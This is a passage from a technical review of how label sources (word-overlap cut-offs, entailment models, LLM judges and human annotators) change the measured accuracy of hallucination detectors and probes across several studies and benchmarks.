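Expected agreement is how often two sources would agree if they kept their overall rates but assigned labels at random. GPT-5.4 marked 99% of the answers as hallucinated and the annotator marked 51%, so they would agree by chance on 0.99 × 0.51 + 0.01 × 0.49, or 51%, of the answers. Kappa is therefore (0.52 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

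The two annotators had a kappa of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88). They agreed least on TruthfulQA (0.69) and most on HotpotQA (0.83), but these two figures are imprecise because each is based on only about 100 answers.

Kappa equals *p* + *q* − 1, the factor by which independent label errors shrink the gap between a detector's AUROC and 0.5, when the annotator and the source mark the same share of answers as hallucinated. If that share is *h*, and the source wrongly marks a share *e* of all answers as hallucinated and misses an equal share, both equal 1 − *e* / (*h*(1 − *h*)). In one run on all 900 answers, GPT-5-mini marked 397 as hallucinated and the annotator marked 401, and kappa was 0.74. The factor is therefore also about 0.74, so a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as about 0.76 if the label errors were independent of the detector's scores.

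This shortcut fails when the two rates differ. GPT-5-mini with the faithfulness prompt had a kappa of only 0.19 on the Mistral-7B answers but a factor of 0.50, so a very low kappa can make the damage to a measured AUROC look worse than it is.

### Word overlap and entailment

For each answering model, Valjakka and colleagues tried every ROUGE-L cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that agreed best with the annotator. The best cut-offs were 0.06, 0.07 and 0.03, roughly a tenth of those in the published papers. Even with these cut-offs, kappa was only 0.40 to 0.48. When they chose the cut-offs using two-thirds of the answers and tested them on the rest, kappa was 0.35 to 0.47.

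The cut-offs are low because the answers are long. A sample of 138 correct answers averaged 48 words, and a 48-word answer that contains a one-word reference has a ROUGE-L score of 0.04, so it would count as hallucinated at a cut-off of 0.3. A cut-off low enough to accept such answers also accepts many wrong ones. At the best cut-offs, ROUGE-L wrongly flagged 48 of the 499 correct answers but missed 197 of the 401 hallucinated ones.

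These cut-offs are not recommendations for other studies, because the three models replied like chat assistants. A study that asks for answers of a few words would need a higher cut-off. The best cut-off also varied among the three models, so using a single cut-off is risky when a paper compares several models.

BERTScore matches words by their vectors, so it can give credit for a synonym. But it did no better overall, with kappas of 0.32 to 0.49 on answers not used to choose the cut-off. Two other similarity scores, METEOR and BARTScore, had kappas in the same range.

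An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. Valjakka and colleagues used one with 11 billion parameters to estimate the probability that the reference implied the answer, and counted the answer as hallucinated if this was below 0.5. Kappa was only 0.03 to 0.05, because the rule flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers. A correct answer can fail this test because a one-word reference such as "Hartford" does not by itself imply that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01, the best value they found, raised kappa to between 0.22 and 0.40.

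### Seven judges and three prompts

The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support. The factual-correctness prompt required a contradiction or a specific false detail, and allowed true additions. It also gave the judge a series of yes-or-no questions to work through. An extended version added rules for unusual cases, such as when the reference is "unknown". The table gives the lowest and highest kappa across the three answering models.

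| Judge | Faithfulness | Factual correctness | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.67–0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.65–0.76 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.67–0.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 | 0.19–0.38 |

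GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were the most capable of the seven judges in the study. With the faithfulness prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement with human annotators on all three sets of answers, while GPT-5.4 had the lowest on two of them. With the factual-correctness prompt, the two models were about equal. Using a leading model with the faithfulness prompt therefore did not ensure high agreement with human annotators.

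GPT-5.4 may simply have followed the instruction more literally than the other model, since almost every long answer contains something that a short reference does not support. Valjakka and colleagues leave the cause of the difference open. They did not collect human labels for faithfulness, so their data cannot show which of the two models applied that criterion better. The RAGTruth benchmark has such labels for document-based answers.

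The change of prompt reduced GPT-5-mini's false alarms across the three sets of answers from 255 to 58, but increased the number of hallucinations it missed from 15 to 66. This is a good tradeoff for most uses. However, the remaining errors are now divided between the two classes, so we can no longer assume that a "correct" label is almost always right.

Llama-3-8B was the exception among the judges, as its agreement with the human annotators fell on two of the three sets of answers when the prompt asked for factual correctness. It fell because the model began to miss most of the hallucinations. All seven judges, including Llama-3-8B, passed a six-question test of the rules in simple cases, one of which was a correct answer with extra true information. Such a test is evidently too easy to show whether a judge can label real answers reliably.

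With the factual-correctness prompts, the commercial judges agreed with one another (pairwise kappas of 0.72 to 0.88) somewhat more than with the annotator (average kappas of 0.65 to 0.75). Either the judges made some of the same mistakes or the annotator made some that they did not. A majority vote would not remove mistakes the judges share.

### Criterion, wording and elaboration

The factual-correctness prompt was longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, and that alone might have improved the labels. To separate the effect of length and structure from the effect of the criterion, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured faithfulness prompt and a short factual-correctness prompt. GPT-5-mini then labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

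| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | κ 0.41, 266 false alarms | κ 0.31, 317 false alarms |
| Factual correctness | κ 0.71, 60 false alarms | κ 0.74, 56 false alarms |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa by 0.31 with the short prompts and by 0.43 with the structured ones. Adding structure raised kappa by only 0.03 for the factual-correctness prompt, which could be chance, and lowered it for the faithfulness prompt. Most of the short factual-correctness prompt's effect comes from a two-sentence definition. Under the second sentence, information missing from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true.

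Both faithfulness prompts also include the instruction "Do not use external knowledge", which the factual-correctness prompts leave out. This difference is hard to avoid, because a judge cannot check whether Paris lies on the Seine from a reference that contains only "Paris". It has to rely on what it learned in training, and errors in what it learned can then affect the labels. This may explain some of the additional misses.

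Valjakka and colleagues tested the same explanation by changing the answers instead of the prompt. They took the 140 answers that both annotators had marked correct and had a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything except the core of each answer, without adding or rewriting a word. People checked the results and rejected two. Removing the elaborations shortened the average answer from 48 words to 16 and cut the faithfulness judge's false-alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%.

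In a typical case, the question was which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference was "Melbourne". GPT-5-mini flagged the full answer, which added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, but accepted the shortened one. It still flagged 32 of the 138 shortened answers, and those false alarms must have other causes. The deletions removed hedges and caveats as well as added facts, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Two of the ten examples in the paper, for instance, open with a remark about being an AI assistant.

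### Agreement falls as answers get longer

The length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers in mid-text, and 192 of these were answers to TruthfulQA questions. The annotators and the judges labelled them as they stood. Agreement with the first annotator was much lower on these answers than on the complete ones:

| Label source | Complete answers | Cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, factual correctness | 0.80 | 0.53 |
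| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Second annotator | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Valjakka and colleagues conclude that every automatic method agrees with a human substantially less than two humans agree with each other. But on complete answers, the three best automatic judges have kappas within a few hundredths of the second annotator's. The gap comes mainly from answers that were cut off.

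Disagreement between the judges and the annotator seems to depend more on an answer's length than on whether it was cut off. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, and 20% to 23% of cut-off answers. A longer answer contains more claims, and a judge or a person has to assess all of them correctly to give the right label. Errors that become more common with length are also a concern for probe studies, because a probe can pick up length from the hidden states.

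The evidence comes only from English questions with short references, answered by models that are small by current standards. One person's labels served as the ground truth, although a second person disagreed with about one in ten of the labels checked. Valjakka and colleagues did not record how often the annotators had to look beyond the reference.

They also did not score any detectors, so their study measures label quality but not its effect on AUROC. Janiak and colleagues (2025) and Santilli and colleagues did score detectors, and each group also ran a smaller human study.

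### Audits in other settings

A judge can agree closely with people when answers are short and easy to check. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. GPT-4 labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference. Three experts also labelled a sample of 200 answers and agreed closely with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.89. GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97% of these answers.

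Two-thirds of the full set of 10,000 questions were yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for elaboration. Hallucinations were also uncommon, at about 11% of answers on average. If the sample had the same rate, marking every answer correct would have matched the experts on about 89% of answers. Agreement of 97% would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.85, which is still high.

With so few hallucinations, the measured AUROC depends heavily on whether the labeling errors are false alarms or misses. In a sample of 200 answers with 22 hallucinations, 97% agreement means six errors. If all six were false alarms, *p* + *q* − 1 would be 0.79, and a true AUROC of 0.95 would be measured as 0.85. If all six were misses, *p* + *q* − 1 would be 0.97, and the same AUROC would be measured as 0.94. The agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to judge the labels.

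Stored labels need checking even for mathematics problems, which have definite final answers. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) repeated one of their comparisons after removing problems whose labels might be defective.

Open-ended advice is much harder to label. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models to coach dental hygiene students. Five LLM judges, using the same prompt, then labelled the same 200 responses from each model.

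| Judge | Flagged for Granite-4.1-8B | Flagged for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 11.5% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39.0% |

The strictest judge flagged 78 of the 200 Qwen3-8B responses, and the most lenient flagged 9. They therefore disagreed on at least 69 responses, and their kappa was at most 0.14. A probe trained on one judge's labels would learn a very different task from a probe trained on the other's.

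The definition in the prompt may be part of the reason, because it combined the two criteria by covering both invented claims and claims that the scenario did not support. A judge that gave more weight to the second criterion would flag more responses.

No dental expert has labelled these responses, so the flag rates alone cannot show which judge was right. Some indication comes from 35 responses that reached the length limit, nearly all of which ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 18 of them and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 17, but Granite-4.2-30B flagged only 2. Granite's low flag rate on the other responses is therefore weak evidence that they were free of hallucinations. GPT-6.1 Sol may have flagged too many responses, since DeShong and colleagues also found flags from one of the two commercial judges that no other judge supported.

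## The same detectors scored under different labels

Researchers can test how labels affect detectors' measured accuracy by keeping the answers and the detectors' scores fixed and changing only the label source. If neither source's errors depended on the scores, then under the formula for independent errors, switching sources would multiply every detector's distance from 0.5 by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. Most groups that tried this found that the ranking changed.

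### ROUGE-L labels and judge labels

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer about 11,600 questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. Each answer got two labels. The first marked an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3. The second came from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which called each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as hallucinations.

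The study covers six detectors, none of which learns from labels, so it includes no supervised probes. Perplexity is high when a model gave its own words a low probability. Semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy use ten sampled answers. The other three, EigenScore, LogDet and eRank, measure how widely hidden states spread out. The table shows the results for Mistral on NQ-Open, with answer length added as a baseline. The last column shows the calculated share of each detector's lead over 0.5 that remains under the judge's labels.

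| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 31% |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 42% |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 45% |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 68% |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 67% |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 6% |

The last column ranges from 6% to 68%. It would be roughly constant if labeling errors were independent of the detectors' scores, so ROUGE-L, the judge, or both make errors that depend on those scores. Semantic entropy also moves from fifth of seven detectors under ROUGE-L to first under the judge.

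The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, which is the fall of 0.268 divided by the lower score, 0.584. Dividing by the ROUGE-L score, the usual way to calculate a drop, gives 31%. The paper uses both methods, reporting eRank's average fall on Llama as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another. Neither method is very informative, because guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

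Switching from ROUGE-L labels to the judge's labels changed detector scores much less for Llama. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 and perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. Averaged over the three datasets, perplexity and both entropy scores improved, some only slightly. The three detectors that read hidden states all did worse, with eRank falling from 0.765 to 0.638. ROUGE-L labels do not inflate every detector's score, and the size of the effect depends on which model wrote the answers.

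Perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral's answers, measured against ROUGE-L labels, may also be high because the score was reversed, so that answers with low perplexity were treated as hallucinated. Janiak and colleagues may have reversed any detector that ranked answers the wrong way round. None of the 216 AUROCs in the paper's full tables is below 0.5, though several detectors are close to guessing and a few would be expected to fall just below. On Mistral's answers, perplexity correlates negatively with length (−0.42), yet perplexity and length both have high AUROCs against ROUGE-L labels, which would fit such a reversal. If perplexity was reversed, a large fall in its AUROC under better labels would be unsurprising.

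Much of the disagreement between the two label sources concerns the format of the answers. The prompt asked for answers as brief as possible, but Mistral often gave longer ones. ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge marked 39.0%. When the prompt included five sample questions with answers of one or two words, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%. Switching from ROUGE-L labels to the judge's lowered EigenScore's average AUROC for Mistral from 0.817 to 0.656 without the samples, and from 0.760 to 0.694 with them. Sample answers make the two label sources agree more, but this doesn't mean that the detectors have become better at recognising false statements.

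### Human labels for disputed answers

Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers to check whether ROUGE-L or the judge was more reliable. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed. The annotators agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.80).

The paper contradicts itself about the outcome. One passage says ROUGE-L had high precision but missed many hallucinations. The results table gives it a precision of 0.401, meaning that people considered only 40% of the answers it flagged to be hallucinated. Its recall, the share of hallucinated answers it caught, was 0.957, the same as the judge's. The abstract agrees with the table.

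The published figures all fit one set of counts, in which people marked 70 answers as hallucinated and 130 as correct:

| Label source | False alarms | Misses | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 | 3 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 100 | 3 | 0.14 |

The precision, recall and agreement figures imply that the two sources disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers, and that people sided with the judge in at least 79% of those cases. The 200 answers cannot all be conflicts, although an appendix describes them that way. If they were, exactly one source would have caught each hallucinated answer, and the two sources could not both have a recall of 0.957.

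Neither kappa measures agreement on ordinary answers. When the judge and ROUGE-L agree, they are probably both right more often than not, so both would likely do better on a random sample. The study is good evidence that the judge is usually right when it disagrees with ROUGE-L on this kind of answer, but weaker evidence of how accurate the judge is overall.

### Answer length as a detector

When scored against ROUGE-L labels, the number of tokens in an answer was a better detector for Mistral than any of the six methods on all three datasets. Answer length had an average AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.817 for EigenScore, the best of the six. Long answers rarely reach the ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3, so a detector that flags them largely reproduces the labelling rule. Under the judge's labels, the average AUROC for length was 0.644.

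Several of the more complicated detectors also correlate with length. For Mistral, the correlation is 0.89 for EigenScore, 0.80 for eRank and 0.63 for semantic entropy. However, a detector that correlates strongly with length does not always have an inflated AUROC. For Llama, perplexity has a correlation of 0.84 with length, but its average AUROC rose slightly under the judge's labels.

Janiak and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. Repetition adds no facts, but it changes the ROUGE-L score. "It was written in 1813" has five words and scores 0.33 against the reference "1813", so it passes the cut-off. Written twice, it scores 0.18 and counts as hallucinated. In the experiment, the AUROC against ROUGE-L labels rose with each repetition. After four repetitions, it had risen from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open, from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD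 and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA.

The detector is not identified in the results. Its starting values on NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's in the main results, but its starting value on SQuAD, 0.842, matches no detector's there (perplexity's was 0.516). If the detector was perplexity, the repetition probably changed its scores as well as the labels, since a repeated sentence is easy for a model to predict. The experiment shows that AUROC against ROUGE-L labels can rise a great deal without any change in the facts, but not which detectors are vulnerable.

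### Seven label sources and two probes

Santilli and colleagues tested more label sources and also included supervised probes. Four models answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The researchers scored eight detection methods against seven label sources, including word-overlap scores, similarity scores based on vectors, the open model Qwen2.5-72B used as a judge, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text agrees with another.

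They also collected four human labels for each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B. The annotators judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference. They could accept extra information as long as it did not contradict the reference or change the meaning, and they were not to look anything up. An answer that was right on the main point but added a false detail could therefore count as correct, though it would count as hallucinated in the 900-answer audit by Valjakka and colleagues.

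AlignScore and the judge agreed most closely with these annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1.0, which accepts an answer of any length if it contains all the words of the reference in the right order. The ranking of the detectors was fairly stable across these three label sources but different under most of the other word-overlap and similarity scores. Since random labelling errors would not have changed the ranking, Santilli and colleagues conclude that the errors correlate with the detectors' scores.

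The two probes were logistic regressions on the hidden state of the final answer token, one trained on the judge's labels and the other on labels from ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 0.5. Santilli and colleagues report that the relative performance of the probes "varies dramatically" with the label source used for scoring, as does the relative performance of perplexity and negative sequence probability (a score that is high when the model gave its whole answer a low probability). This is the most direct evidence in these studies that the choice of labels also affects the measured performance of supervised probes.

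Several details limit the conclusions one can draw from this comparison. The discussion does not treat the two probes separately, so it does not establish whether each did best on the kind of labels it was trained on, which would be the clearest sign that a probe had copied its label source's mistakes. The judge that supplied one probe's training labels also supplied test labels, which gives that probe an advantage. The 450 human labels served to check the label sources, not to score the probes.

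Training on ROUGE-L recall also makes this a mild test. Recall ignores the length of the answer, whereas labels from the usual ROUGE-L score train a probe to treat long answers as hallucinated. A probe trained on those labels might well change rank even more, but this experiment does not include one. Recall has other faults that a probe could learn. If the reference is "George W. Bush", the wrong answer "George H. W. Bush" contains all three parts in order and has a recall of 1.0. Santilli and colleagues also point out that a model could satisfy the rule by listing several answers, one of which is right.

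### Conflicting results for length

Both studies found that answer length scores worse as a hallucination detector under judge labels than under ROUGE-L, but they differ on how much worse. In Santilli and colleagues' study, the length baselines ranked last under the judge and AlignScore, while Janiak and colleagues conclude that length can match or beat sophisticated detectors even under a judge.

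Part of the difference comes from how they define length. Santilli and colleagues counted the tokens or characters of a single answer. The strongest baselines of Janiak and colleagues are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of ten sampled answers. Answer lengths that vary between attempts may indicate that the model is uncertain, so the standard deviation is a crude sampling-based detector. With example answers in the prompt, it had an average AUROC of 0.751 for Llama under the judge's labels, compared with 0.671 for the length of one answer.

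The prompts also differed. Santilli and colleagues asked for one short but complete sentence, so length does little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In the other study, the models were told to answer in as few words as possible. A model that knew the answer could write "Paris", while one that did not might write a paragraph or explain why it could not answer. These refusals counted as hallucinations, so length would help detect them. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models also write more when they are wrong, because one error leads to another, but they did not test this.

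A detector's rank also depends on which detectors it is compared with. Under the judge's labels, the length of a single answer ranked between third and sixth out of seven against the six detectors of Janiak and colleagues, depending on the model and the prompt. It never beat semantic entropy on average. "Competitive" here means better than some weak methods, and an AUROC of about 0.65 could easily rank last against stronger ones.

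No one has varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes. The two results are compatible, though. An answer's length can help predict whether it is true, and how much it helps depends on how the prompt makes the model write. Labeling answers with ROUGE-L then makes length look more predictive than it is.

*On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, an earlier workshop paper by Santilli and colleagues, also used length to explain why two published evaluations had reached different conclusions about which detectors work best. One evaluation had used labels based on overlapping text, and the other had used a judge. Santilli and colleagues repeated both procedures and attributed the conflict to scores such as sequence probability, which benefit from overlap labels because they are sensitive to length.

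### High and low cut-offs

In the human study by Janiak and colleagues, ROUGE-L wrongly flagged 100 answers as hallucinations and missed 3 hallucinations. In the 900-answer audit by Valjakka and colleagues, it mostly made the opposite error on Mistral-7B's answers, missing 83 hallucinations and wrongly flagging only 6 answers.

The cut-offs account for this. The first study used 0.3 and the second used 0.03 for Mistral-7B. When the reference is a single word, an answer containing that word can be up to 5 words long and still count as correct at 0.3, and up to 65 words long at 0.03. With the lower cut-off, almost any answer that shares a word with the reference counts as correct. This includes answers that give the reference correctly but add something false, which the audit counts as hallucinated.

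No cut-off between these two solves the problem, as three examples from Janiak and colleagues illustrate. The scores follow from the ROUGE-L formula.

| Reference | Answer | Right or wrong | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | right | 0.15 |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | wrong | 0.50 |
| Relief (shown on a topographic map) | Elevation | right | 0.00 |

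Any cut-off that accepts the first answer also accepts the second, and no cut-off above zero accepts the third.

Even so, the cut-off of 0.3 seems to have caused much of the error. When Janiak and colleagues used the ROUGE-L score without a cut-off to predict the judge's labels, it had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. It did better than the four other automatic scores they tried, including BERTScore. ROUGE-L ranks answers reasonably well, but a fixed cut-off divides them in the wrong place when the model writes more than expected.

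Santilli and colleagues compared labels with human annotations over a range of cut-offs and found that ROUGE-L and sentence-vector similarity were also sensitive to the cut-off. Some published cut-offs gave nearly every answer the same label, and those labels matched the annotators' no better than chance. The best cut-off also varied by dataset. AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall depended much less on the cut-off.

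An older result seems to contradict these findings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) tested whether their conclusions in *Semantic Uncertainty*, the paper that introduced semantic entropy, depended on the rule for judging answers correct. On TriviaQA, the rule barely changed the AUROCs, even though requiring an exact match considerably lowered the measured accuracy. On CoQA, where questions refer to a text and the answers are longer and more varied, only the exact-match rule gave clearly different results.

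Answer format may explain this. Santilli and colleagues note that word-overlap scores date from when researchers trained systems on a dataset's own answers, so the systems learned to write in the same style. Chat models don't do this unless prompted to. If a model's answers match the references in length and form, changing the overlap rule will relabel few of them, or at least won't relabel long answers disproportionately. A check on terse answers can therefore be falsely reassuring about a model that replies in full sentences.

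### Choosing a favourable label source

If the ranking depends on the labels, researchers can make a detector look good, even unintentionally, by choosing the right label source. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the most favourable source for each of 14 scores, including answer length, whose standing improved greatly. The share of comparisons in which a score was among the three best rose for 13 of the 14. It rose from 13% to 44% for perplexity, to 50% for the probability of the least likely token in the answer, and to 33% for semantic entropy.

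Some of this increase is luck, because the most favourable of many noisy measurements will be above average even if no label source is biased. But random errors would not produce the clear pattern of disagreement on CoQA and SQuAD. Rankings under different judges resembled each other, as did many of the rankings under word-overlap scores, and the main difference was between these two groups.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also tried tasks for which a program can decide whether an answer is right. In one, the model completed computer code and the program ran tests on it. In another, called COLLIE, the model wrote text that had to satisfy exact rules. Labels from such programs need no reference answer or cut-off, and they can be used to check judges. The judges did poorly on COLLIE, where only the largest ones, given a prompt adapted to the task, ranked the detectors in an order that correlated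 with the ranking from the program's labels. A text can satisfy all the rules and have nothing in common with the stored example, and the judges tended to treat that difference as an error.

Judges that work for trivia questions may therefore be unsuitable for other tasks. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same for several other automatic sources of labels. The study compared six types of metric, of the kind that often supply labels, with existing annotations of dialogue responses and answers, but did not re-score probes or sampling-based detectors. One metric, a classifier called Critic that was trained on dialogue data, reached an F1 score of 0.83 on one part of a dialogue dataset, while GPT-4 scored 0.77. On two parts of another benchmark, HaluEval, Critic scored 0.49 and 0.53, about as good as random labels. GPT-4 was the most consistent,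 with scores from 0.66 to 0.84.

They also show how two poor sources can appear to confirm each other. On two parts of the dialogue dataset, a consistency model and a similarity score were right about the same responses more than 80% of the time, because both marked every response as hallucinated and most of the responses were hallucinated.

### Refusals

Even with a good judge, researchers have to decide how to label an answer such as "I don't know". Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations, while *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors meant to work on models they were not trained on, counts them as truthful. With sample answers in the prompt, Llama refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. The judge marked 29% of its responses correct, and counting the refusals as truthful would raise that to 48%.

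A detector can recognise a refusal from its distinctive wording, without any information about the facts. A probe can therefore raise its AUROC by flagging refusals if they count as hallucinations, or by giving them its lowest scores if they count as truthful. Both AUROCs would describe hallucination detection on the same answers, but more than a quarter of the answers labelled hallucinated under the first rule would be labelled truthful under the second.

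## Benchmarks that supply the right and wrong answers

Some benchmarks supply a right and a wrong answer to each question, so their labels don't depend on a cut-off or a judge's verdict. As with SAPLMA's statements, the language model only reads the answers, and a probe classifies the model's hidden states as it reads. But in these benchmarks the right and wrong answers often come from different sources, so a probe can learn to tell the sources apart without detecting errors.

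### Where the answers come from

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) contains 30,000 wrong texts written by ChatGPT, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and news summaries. Probe studies often use the question-answering part, which takes its questions, right answers and background passages from HotpotQA. ChatGPT received all three, with an instruction to write a plausible but false answer. It wrote two candidates for each question and picked the more convincing one. For a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the right answer is "Conservative" and ChatGPT's wrong answer is "Labour Party".

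The instruction listed four ways for ChatGPT to answer wrongly: contradict the passage, misunderstand the question, draw a conclusion that the passage does not support, or give an answer that is too general or too specific. The last type accounts for 5,102 of the 10,000 wrong answers. But an answer that is too general can be true and still carry the label "hallucinated", such as "a town in Kentucky" when the question asks for a city. Li and colleagues acknowledge that data quality depends on how well ChatGPT followed a complicated instruction.

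TruthfulQA offers a choice of answers to each of its 817 questions, and the wrong ones imitate mistakes that people make. Researchers pair correct answers with incorrect ones. For example, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) pairs the standard correct choice for each question with a randomly chosen incorrect one.

### Clues in the wording

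HaluEval takes its right answers from an existing dataset, and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. The instruction allowed a wrong answer to have "about 5 more words" than the right one, so ChatGPT could answer the question about the Royal Spa Centre in six words where the reference has one. As a hypothetical example, if the wrong answer were longer in 90% of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and shorter in the rest, word count alone would distinguish them with an AUROC of 0.9, without any information about the facts.

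The passage supplies another clue if the model reads it along with the answer. In an example from Li and colleagues' instruction, the passage contains the right answer, "U.S. Highway 60", word for word, but not the wrong answer, "U.S. Highway 70". A program that searched the passage for each answer would label both correctly. TruthfulQA has no passage, but its answers may differ in tone. For example, a truthful answer about what happens to people who swallow chewing gum has to deny a myth, while a false one can assert something dramatic.

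The wording of HaluEval's question-answering examples may contain clues to which answers are wrong, even though Li and colleagues intended the benchmark to be difficult and ChatGPT itself judged only 62.6% of these examples correctly. ChatGPT saw only a few worked examples in its prompt, whereas a probe trains on hundreds or thousands of labelled answers and can pick up any regularity in them. ChatGPT's failures also suggest that many of the wrong answers are easy to spot, because the "too general or too specific" type makes up half of the wrong answers but only 278 of the 3,109 that ChatGPT failed to recognise.

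Hidden states carry information about the words the model has read, so a probe can use all of these clues. The natural control is a text-only baseline, a classifier trained only on the words of the same answers. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's AUROC is no evidence that the model represents truth.

### Probes and sampling on the same pairs

Aiersilan compared probes with sampling-based detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using four datasets of 400 items each. All three models were quantized, meaning their weights were stored at low precision (4 bits each) to save memory. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the three models for two of the datasets.

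| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, best layer | 0.997–0.998 | 0.904–0.915 |
| EigenScore, ten samples | 0.439–0.529 | 0.433–0.525 |
| Self-consistency, identical wording | 0.467–0.505 | 0.500–0.502 |
| Self-consistency, similar meaning | 0.465–0.522 | 0.478–0.541 |
| Attention entropy, best of three layers | 0.866–0.941 | 0.489–0.603 |

Self-consistency here means agreement among five sampled answers. Across all four datasets, no sampling-based score was above 0.541 or below 0.425.

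Attention entropy, in the last row, measures how widely the last token of the answer spreads its attention over the preceding text. On HaluEval, it worked best in the model's first layer. Aiersilan put the background passage in front of each question, and suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer has done very little processing, so simple word matching might explain the result, since an answer that repeats words from the passage could draw attention to them. If a single number from the first layer reaches 0.94, a probe that scores 0.998 may not need to detect whether the answer is true.

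The other two datasets were FEVER, a collection of claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, and a synthetic set of simple facts such as capitals and chemical symbols. Probes reached at least 0.998 on the synthetic set. The stated size of that set is 400 items, but it draws on 78 facts that each yield one true and one false item, which makes only 156. Some statements probably repeat, so probes may have been tested on statements that were also in their training data.

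### Why sampling scores at chance

No sampling-based detector could have done well in this comparison. Such a detector computes its score from the model's own samples for a question, without using the listed answer. When each question is listed once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, both answers get the same score.

AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one, which makes *n*² comparisons. In *n* of them, both answers belong to the same question, so the scores tie and count as half. The others can be matched up. For questions *i* and *j*, one comparison sets the wrong answer to *i* against the right answer to *j*, and another sets the wrong answer to *j* against the right answer to *i*. If *s*ᵢ is higher than *s*ⱼ, the first comparison is in the right order and the second is not. Half of these comparisons therefore count too:

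AUROC = [n/2 + n(n − 1)/2] / n² = 0.5

A perfect measure of the model's uncertainty would get the same result. Using only one answer per question, chosen by coin toss, does not help. The samples contain no information about the toss, so the AUROC is 0.5 on average.

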